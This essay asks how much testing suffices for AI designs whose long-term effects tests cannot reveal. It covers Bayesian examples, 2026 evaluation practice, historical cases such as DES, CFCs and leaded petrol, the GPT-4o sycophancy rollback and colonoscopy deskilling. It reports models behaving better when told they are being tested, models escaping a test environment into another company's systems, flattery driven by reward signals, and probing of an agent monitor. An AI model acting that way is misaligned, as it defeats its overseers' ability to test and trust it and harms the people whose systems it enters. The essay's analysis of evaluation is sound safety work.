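# How much testing is enough for an AI design whose long-term effects tests cannot show

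## What would "enough testing" mean for an AI design?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and a few outside groups test it, usually for some weeks. Suppose a chatbot passes every test. It refuses to help with weapons, gives sensible answers about medicine, and never lies in a way the testers can catch. The company releases it, and a few hundred million people start talking to it, many of them every day. Ten years of use might make them worse writers, leave them with fewer friends, or lead them to hand over decisions they once made themselves. It might equally make them healthier and better informed. A few weeks of testing reveal almost nothing about these effects, but somebody still has to decide whether the testing was enough.

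That decision is about an *AI design*, which is a model together with its training method and the way people use it. The same model in a homework helper and in a companion app therefore makes two designs, and their effects could differ a lot. A *test* is any trial whose result could count for or against a claim about the design. A *long-term effect* is a consequence that appears or becomes recognisable only well after testing ends.

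Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a design meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the design is what people need. Much AI safety testing is verification. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for instance, presents an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which is a specification someone can write down and score against. The firm combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which checks whether the refusals hold up against common tricks.

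The ten-year question is about validation, and it doesn't fit the usual form of a test. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" A decade of use is not a specific input, and it could go badly even if every reply in it were right on its own. Anthropic acknowledges a related limit. When it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

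*Conclusive validation* would be evidence that settles beyond reasonable dispute whether a design meets its requirement. A long clean test record falls well short of that, though people often talk as if it came close. The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity's office agent that gets through 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details, and separates four claims people might then make: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the suite, that it will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. Each claim needs different evidence. The test record establishes what happened in the tests, but it can only make the claim that the agent will not leak in use more or less probable.

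How much a clean result raises the probability that a design is safe depends on the test. The *prior* is the probability an evaluator gives to a claim before seeing the results, and the *posterior* is the probability afterward. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the chatbot seriously harms its users over time, and the tests would catch that harm nine times in ten, with no false alarms. Out of 100 such designs, 20 are harmful and 2 of those pass, along with all 80 harmless ones. So if the tests come back clean, the posterior probability of harm is 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

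If the tests catch the harm only one time in ten, 18 harmful designs pass along with the 80 harmless ones, and the posterior probability of harm is 18 out of 98, or about 18%. The evaluator has learned almost nothing from the same clean record. If the harm takes years to show, three weeks of testing has almost no chance of catching it, and the posterior stays at about 20%.

### What tests miss

Harms get past testing for at least five different reasons. The first four examples are invented.

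- Some effects are rare: a chatbot recommends a lethal drug dose once in ten million conversations, and the testers run a hundred thousand.
- Some are delayed: a tutoring program raises its pupils' marks this year, and five years later they cannot write an essay without it.
- Some are cumulative across many users: an assistant nudges each person's opinions by an amount too small to notice, all in the same direction, and a whole country's politics shifts.
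- Some depend on circumstances that nobody can stage: a million copies of a financial adviser behave sensibly until a real panic, when they all recommend selling within the same hour.
- Some stay hidden because the model behaves differently when tested: a coding model cheats less once a line in its instructions identifies the task as a test.

A harm can belong to several of these categories at once. If the chatbot makes its users lonelier, the effect is delayed for each user and cumulative for society. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Running more trials is an obvious way to catch rare harms, though how well it works depends on the statistics. It does not help with a harm that takes five years to appear.

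The hidden kind can fool a tester with a result that looks excellent, and there is now some evidence on it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The most recent figures are for a model that Anthropic sells under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking so that anyone can use it, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access.

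Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness pushed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because without an estimate nobody can correct the audit's results for that effect.

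One small experiment measured how much telling a model about a test changes its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes placing Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, then adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took the forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, in that setting, a tester who told Fable 5.2 about the test would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

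### Two meanings of "enough"

"Enough testing" can mean that the evidence has reached a stated level of confidence, for example a posterior probability of serious harm below 5%. It can also mean that further testing would take more resources than it is worth. A design can meet the second standard within a year even if it never meets the first.

Suppose the evaluator with the 20% prior assigns 12 of those 20 points to harms that testing could reveal and the other 8 to harms that take years to develop, which no test before release will show. The *detection rate* for the first kind is 10%, meaning that if the design has such a harm, each month of testing has a 10% chance of exposing it. If testing keeps finding nothing, the 12 points shrink towards zero while the 8 points, and the 80 for a harmless design, stay the same. Her posterior therefore falls towards 8 out of 88, or about 9%. It never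 gets below 5%, so no amount of testing is enough by the confidence standard.

Suppose finding a harm before release saves 100 units of damage, and each month of testing costs half a unit in salaries and in benefits that users go without. In the first month, the chance of finding a harm is 10% of 12%, or 1.2%, so testing is worth 1.2 units, more than it costs. Each clean month makes it less likely that a detectable harm is present, which makes the next month of testing less valuable. After ten clean months, the chance of finding a harm in the eleventh is about 0.45%, so another month is worth 0.45 units and costs 0.5. She should stop testing at that point, even though the probability of harm is still about 13%.

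A 13% chance of losing 100 units is worrying, even if the cost standard has been met. The standard determines only when to stop testing, so the company must still decide whether to release the chatbot. The expected loss is 13 units, and if the chatbot's benefits don't exceed that, the company should change the design, restrict its use or drop it. More testing of the same sort isn't the way to make that decision.

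Testing is also worth continuing for longer when the stakes are higher. If the harm is ten times as large, the stopping point moves from ten months to 32. The 9% floor stays the same because it depends only on how much of the prior probability is on problems that tests can't detect.

### Pre-release testing in late 2026

Developers do most of the testing themselves and publish the results in a *system card*, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking, alignment (whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend), and how the model handles requests that touch on bias or a user's wellbeing. The wellbeing tests come closest to the ten-year question, but they examine how the model handles requests and do not measure what happens to the person.

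The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. So the step from scores to a verdict involves a good deal of judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, to assess its main risk categories, Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good, but he wants to know what score on the biological tests would have triggered a stricter category.

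Outside evaluators get less time and see less. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It could read the model's reasoning and worked through an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts to a model and receive its replies. METR based its assessment mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It used its own tests as a supplement.

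METR (2026) dates its observations of the next version to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 9 November. In both cases METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party evaluations have tested saved versions of a model through an API. AI companies' safety frameworks promise outside testing only "as appropriate" or where "feasible". Some rules are firmer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

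Government testing is harder to describe, partly because governments keep it private. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to hand over key documents. In Britain, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the AI Security Institute would not get to test either company's new models. Yet the November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the institute's testing, as the contents list in Mowshowitz shows.

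The largest change of 2026 is that some evaluators now work inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could never have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

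In November OpenAI signed up four groups for longer stays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work starting in early December. OpenAI decides which further access to grant, may request redactions of non-public information, and bars publication of results on models it has not released. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

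Evaluators have never claimed much for their science. "The evals are not ready," METR's policy director said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, around the start of 2024. The tests have improved since then, but so have the models. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to score above 16 hours, where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and model access that rigorous work needs. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* goes further, listing among Apollo's standing positions that evaluations alone cannot assure a system's safety. Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, a long time by the field's standards, studying the models'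 behaviour, with no plan to follow the people who use them.

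## Why did some technologies that looked harmless cause harm years later?

Other industries have released products for much longer than AI companies, and some of those products passed their tests but did serious harm decades later. Three well-documented examples are diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray; and leaded petrol. They caused harm for different reasons, and a shortage of tests was hardly the problem with leaded petrol.

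### DES

Charles Dodds and colleagues made DES, the first synthetic oestrogen that worked when swallowed, in 1938. It was cheap, and nobody held a patent, so any drug company could produce it. It sold under more than 200 brand names. A failing pregnancy causes oestrogen to drop, but doctors in the 1940s believed that the drop caused miscarriages, so giving pregnant women more oestrogen seemed sensible. American doctors prescribed DES to prevent miscarriages from 1947.

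The early testing of the pregnancy drug DES was poor. *The DES story* (Ibarreta and Swan, 2001) describes trials by Olive and George Smith that had no control group, so nobody could tell how many of the women would have carried their babies to term without the drug. Nobody ran long-term toxicity tests. In the early 1950s two teams compared DES with a placebo in randomised trials. The larger trial, which Dieckmann and colleagues published in 1953, found no significant difference in pregnancy outcomes, but doctors went on prescribing the drug for nearly two more decades. In 1978 two researchers reanalysed Dieckmann's data, using methods that were available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes its makers sold it to prevent.

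The worst harm from DES took about 20 years to appear, in the daughters of women who had taken it. In 1970 Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported seven young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a vaginal cancer that doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital had never seen in that age group. The epidemiologist Dick Clapp recounts that one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES, which led the doctors to ask the other patients about it.

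By 1971 there was an eighth patient, and Herbst's team ran a *case-control study*, which compares the pasts of people who already have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 controls' mothers had.

The study had only eight patients, but chance is a very poor explanation of the result. Each patient was compared with four controls. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, then in a group of five women where only one had a mother who took DES, that woman would be the patient a fifth of the time. She was the patient in all seven such groups, which would happen by chance with a probability of (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

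Doctors noticed the cancer because it was so rare in young women. Ibarreta and Swan cite an estimate that it struck fewer than one exposed daughter in 1,000. At that upper limit, a region with 10,000 exposed daughters would have ten young women with a disease that doctors don't expect at their age, and somebody would start asking why.

Suppose DES had instead caused ten extra cases of breast cancer in the same group. About one American woman in eight gets breast cancer at some point, so doctors would expect 1,250 cases and see 1,260. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 33 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra ten. No doctor would think to ask a patient what her mother took while pregnant with her.

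Luck also helped reveal the danger. The first seven patients all went to one hospital, where DES use had been high because the Smiths had run early experiments there. Ibarreta and Swan argue that the danger might well have stayed hidden if the patients had gone to several hospitals. The drug's much more common injuries might have stayed hidden too. Many DES daughters had malformed wombs or abnormal tissue, and they had more ectopic pregnancies, miscarriages and premature births. Doctors could find the tissue changes only with a special examination, and before 1971 they had no reason to perform one.

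A longer trial would have caught some of this. About 840 women took DES in Dieckmann's trial, so they would have had roughly 420 daughters. At one cancer per 1,000 daughters, following all of them for 20 years would probably have found no cancers, though it could well have found the malformations. But doctors already had good reason to stop prescribing DES, even without proof of harm, because the trial had shown that it didn't work.

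Nobody had predicted this particular cancer, but there were warnings. Researchers reported cancers in animals given DES as early as 1938. In 1948, 23 years before Herbst's study, Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed in the treatment, wrote that it might have latent effects on the infant's reproductive system.

### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, and his colleagues found that a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine did the same job and was neither flammable nor poisonous. Midgley showed this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

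These were sensible tests for a chemical that might leak into a kitchen, and the results were right. CFCs did make refrigerators safer. Manufacturers went on to use them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

CFCs did their damage in the stratosphere. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃) by taking one of its oxygen atoms. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that oxygen away, which frees the chlorine to destroy another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone absorbs much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a gas that is harmless to breathe can still injure people far from where it was released.

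CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone worked out that they could damage the ozone layer. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Nobody observed the damage until 1985, when Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The loss was far larger and faster than the calculations had suggested, because they had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production.

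The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* collects 14 such histories, including the DES chapter. It distinguishes between *risk*, where people know both the harm and its probability, *uncertainty*, where they know the harm but not its probability, and *ignorance*, where they do not know that the harm exists. The report classes CFC damage before 1974 as ignorance, though it allows that some people may think important clues were missed earlier.

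"Ignorance" seems the right word for 1930. Midgley could have tested the gas on a million people for 50 years and learned nothing about ozone. He would have needed a theory of stratospheric chlorine, which no chemist had. But he could have known that CFCs don't break down. The agency's editors suggest treating such persistence as a warning, since a substance that lasts for decades has more time to cause unexpected effects.

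Stopping the use of CFCs worked, but slowly. The action that began in 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) that cite United Nations figures. Those numbers compare the real world with a modelled one, so they depend on assumptions about how CFC use would have grown. Some of the gas that escaped before 1987 is still in the atmosphere, because the most common CFC in old refrigerators lasts about a century.

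### Leaded petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a rattle that wastes power and damages the engine. Alcohol also worked, but an engine needed far more of it. General Motors put leaded petrol on sale in 1923.

Everyone involved in adding lead to gasoline knew that it was a poison. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, several after violent hallucinations. The seller suspended sales the following spring, and the US Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

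A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and found no definite signs of lead absorption in drivers who had used leaded petrol for around two years. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer use might cause less obvious chronic disease and asked the government to keep studying the fuel, but the government didn't fund that work. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s around nine-tenths of American petrol contained lead.

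Plenty of testing followed over the next 40 years, and the lead industry paid for much of it. The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who lived far from any traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural level, which meant Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with each other. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren who had no symptoms of poisoning. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. Needleman later co-wrote the lead chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of histories, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

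Nobody at the 1925 conference predicted a loss of four IQ points, and no test of the time could have measured it. The European Environment Agency notes that researchers later found that lead also causes heart disease in adults, and does damage at lower and lower doses. But Henderson had foreseen slow mass poisoning in general terms, and the committee had named the follow-up that would have checked for it. More of the same testing would not have helped, because for decades it mostly reassured people. Independent researchers with public money might have found the harm much sooner. A government could also have required some evidence of safety before it let a known poison spread through every city.

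### How the tests went wrong

In all three cases people measured the wrong outcome. Doctors counted miscarriages, Midgley checked for poisoning and fire, and the 1926 committee looked for lead poisoning in working men. Most of these results were accurate but had little bearing on cancer in a grown-up daughter, the ozone layer or a child's schoolwork.

The harm also fell on people and systems outside the test. This left a gap in the data and also removed the complaints that usually expose a bad product. A woman who took DES and had a healthy baby was grateful to her doctor, and a driver whose engine ran smoothly bought more of the same petrol. The people harmed had often not been born yet, or could not connect their illness with something someone else had bought.

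Use of these technologies grew much faster than knowledge of their harm. Suppose the use of a product doubles every three years and its harm takes 20 years to show. By the time the first victims fall ill, annual use is about 100 times what it was when they were exposed (2 to the power of 20/3). Even if everyone stops using the product that day, people will keep falling ill for another 20 years. Use of DES did not grow this steadily, but Ibarreta and Swan show that diagnoses of the cancer closely followed sales of the drug with a lag of about 20 years. The US National Institutes of Health estimates that 4.8 million pregnant American women took DES.

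The European Environment Agency argues that CFCs and leaded petrol did more damage, for longer, because each had a near-monopoly. Nobody had spent 40 years improving the alternatives, and their prices left out the harm they caused, so substitutes always looked expensive.

People also tend to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. In 1965 Dodds looked back on his invention, noted that nobody had run long-term toxicity tests on it, and said people should be thankful it had proved "such a non-toxic substance". The first people who would get cancer from it were already teenagers. Lovelock made much the same mistake about CFCs a year before Molina and Rowland's calculation. Neither man was careless. Both had seen years of use without visible harm, but nobody had been looking where harm would show, so those years were very weak evidence of safety.

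### The products that turned out fine

An obvious objection is that anyone can find a pattern in three disasters. People have introduced many thousands of products that looked harmless, and plenty of them were, but historians rarely study the long-term effects of harmless products such as the zip fastener.

The same objection applies to the European Environment Agency's books. The first describes its subject as the histories of "a selection of hazards". The agency says the editors of the second chose its topics with advice from a board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. That is a reasonable way to find instructive cases, but it can't show how common such cases are.

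Hindsight can also make warnings look more reliable than they were. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, its editors began by asking each author when the first credible scientific warning came. An author who already knows that a product was dangerous and searches the archives for someone who said so will usually find someone.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new products will do serious harm, and that 200 of the 1,000 attract a credible warning, including 18 of the harmful 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A historian who studies the 20 disasters finds an ignored warning in 90% of them and concludes that officials should have listened. But an official at the time has 200 warnings to consider, and only 18 of them, or 9%, are right. The warnings are still useful, since they raise the probability of harm from 2% to 9%.

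A study in a neighbouring field helps show how much this kind of selection can distort a conclusion. For years scholars argued, mostly from famous cases such as genetically modified food, that Europe had overtaken the United States as the more cautious regulator around 1990. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to check this without choosing the cases themselves. They pooled hundreds of published lists of risks, merged the duplicates to leave 2,878, and drew 100 at random. They then scored which side regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

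They found no significant difference between the two on average over the whole period, and only modest evidence of a shift towards Europe after 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, add that only 5% of the sampled risks showed the full reversal that the political scientist David Vogel had described in a book. They blame the disagreement mainly on how each side picked its cases. Their study did not measure how often products cause harm, but it shows that a list of famous cases can mislead even when every case on it is accurate.

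### The false alarms

One way to balance a list of missed harms is to collect false alarms, cases where a government acted against a danger that wasn't there. For the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), they reported finding 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

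Their definition has two parts. A regulator must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. They took that phrase from the UN climate panel's scale, where it means 67% to 95%. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and then at the journals. Adding up the verdicts in their published list gives these totals:

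| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created or threatened another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

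The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and an American decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. The ozone entry helps their argument because a book published in 1994, seven years after governments agreed to cut CFCs, still presented ozone depletion as a false alarm.

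But the count of four depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. A case qualifies only if there is strong evidence that the suspected hazard is harmless, and such evidence is very hard to get. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in humans. A groundless scare can therefore stay in the "jury is still out" row for decades. If all 32 cases in that row turned out to be groundless, the count would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

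The review first appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea but objected that the team had called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued that in some cases they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Criteria like these could lead the team to classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would also explain why they found so few false alarms. This objection matters because 28 of the 88 verdicts depend on these criteria. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, for example, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe.

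Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone can re-sort them. A less careful attack came from the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, in an article on the Cambridge Network website. The Alliance called the 2013 volume "highly political", and the preface does open by denouncing inequality and "the adulation of wealth". But the Alliance also wrongly claimed that the review treats the safety of the MMR vaccine as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner list MMR among the alarms that never led to regulation, and they cite several reviews that found no good evidence of a link with autism.

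A more basic problem is that the 88 cases are a list of complaints, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. Four of those complaints counted as false alarms under one particular definition. We can't infer from this what share of all precautionary rules were mistakes, because nobody drew a sample of the rules.

A false alarm can often be called off, while some kinds of harm can't be undone, and this is part of the agency's case for caution. But a precaution that looks harmless can also do permanent harm, as one did in 1976. That year a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killed one of them and reminded experts of the 1918 pandemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and many of the scientists who advised President Ford thought the vaccine was safe and there was little to lose. About 40 million people were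 vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease struck fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people but about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, a side effect too rare for a small trial to find.

### How often does this happen?

To work out how often products that look harmless later cause harm, researchers would need to list new products as they came out, record which ones looked safe at the time, and follow all of them for several decades. Drug regulators come closest, because they keep dated records of everything they approve. No such list exists for technology in general. The 2,878 risks that Hammitt and colleagues collected can't serve as one, because they include only things somebody already considered a risk, and a list made that way in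 1930 would have left out CFCs.

Writing about disasters makes harm look more common than it is. But the breast cancer example suggests that some harms are never recorded, because they add a little to something already common and nobody can pick them out. Without counts of harmful products and of products that looked harmless, it isn't possible to say which of these two errors is larger.

An evaluator who needs a prior for a new design can conclude from this record that the probability of serious delayed harm is above zero, and that 20 years of apparent safety is sometimes too short to rule it out. She can't determine from the record whether to start at 2% or 20%. In the example of the chatbot whose slow harms no pre-release test would reveal, the answer depends mostly on that choice.

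## What harms of AI systems have appeared only after release?

The public has had chatbots like ChatGPT only since late 2022, so nobody could yet have seen them cause a harm that takes 20 years to show, as the DES cancers did. There is less evidence for harms that take longer to appear. One clear harm took days to come to light, others may have built up over weeks or months, and some exist so far only in experiments or in arguments about the future.

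### The flattering ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's tests.

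The problem began in training. OpenAI uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, *reward signals* score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement, and it weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model more flattering.

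OpenAI then tested the combined model. *Offline evaluations*, which run a model on stored questions, gave generally good results in maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and users who are flattered usually aren't malicious. In an *A/B test*, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and habits.

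OpenAI has expert testers chat with each model before launch, and some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model on the strength of its good test results despite the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

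The A/B test may have been worse than useless here, because users like flattery. Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that users prefer half of the ordinary updates and 80% of the sycophantic ones to the old version. Out of 100 updates, 45 ordinary and 8 sycophantic ones would pass. About 15% of the updates that passed would then be sycophantic, compared with 10% before the test.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a great many could have used the flattering version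 in that time.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat personality problems, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early-access phase for some updates, so that volunteers could report problems before the wider release.

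This harm fits none of the five kinds very well. The flattery was common, immediate and visible in single replies, and OpenAI missed it because nobody was scoring for it. A simple test could have caught it by presenting the model with a bad business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts. That test would not show the delayed effects of months of flattery on a person.

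### Doctors without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancer, so hospitals track this share, called the *adenoma detection rate*. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. The trials compared what doctors find with and without AI, but did not measure whether using it changes the doctors' own skills.

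*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

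Before they had the AI tool, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the tool, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without it, the doctors missed adenomas they would have found before.

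Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI had made the doctors less attentive, and that trials of these tools therefore overstate the benefit, because they compare AI with doctors already affected by it. But the patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more people off their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain the drop in detection. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before AI was introduced. The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that the clinics didn't record. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

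A larger trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
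|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one would fit the data.

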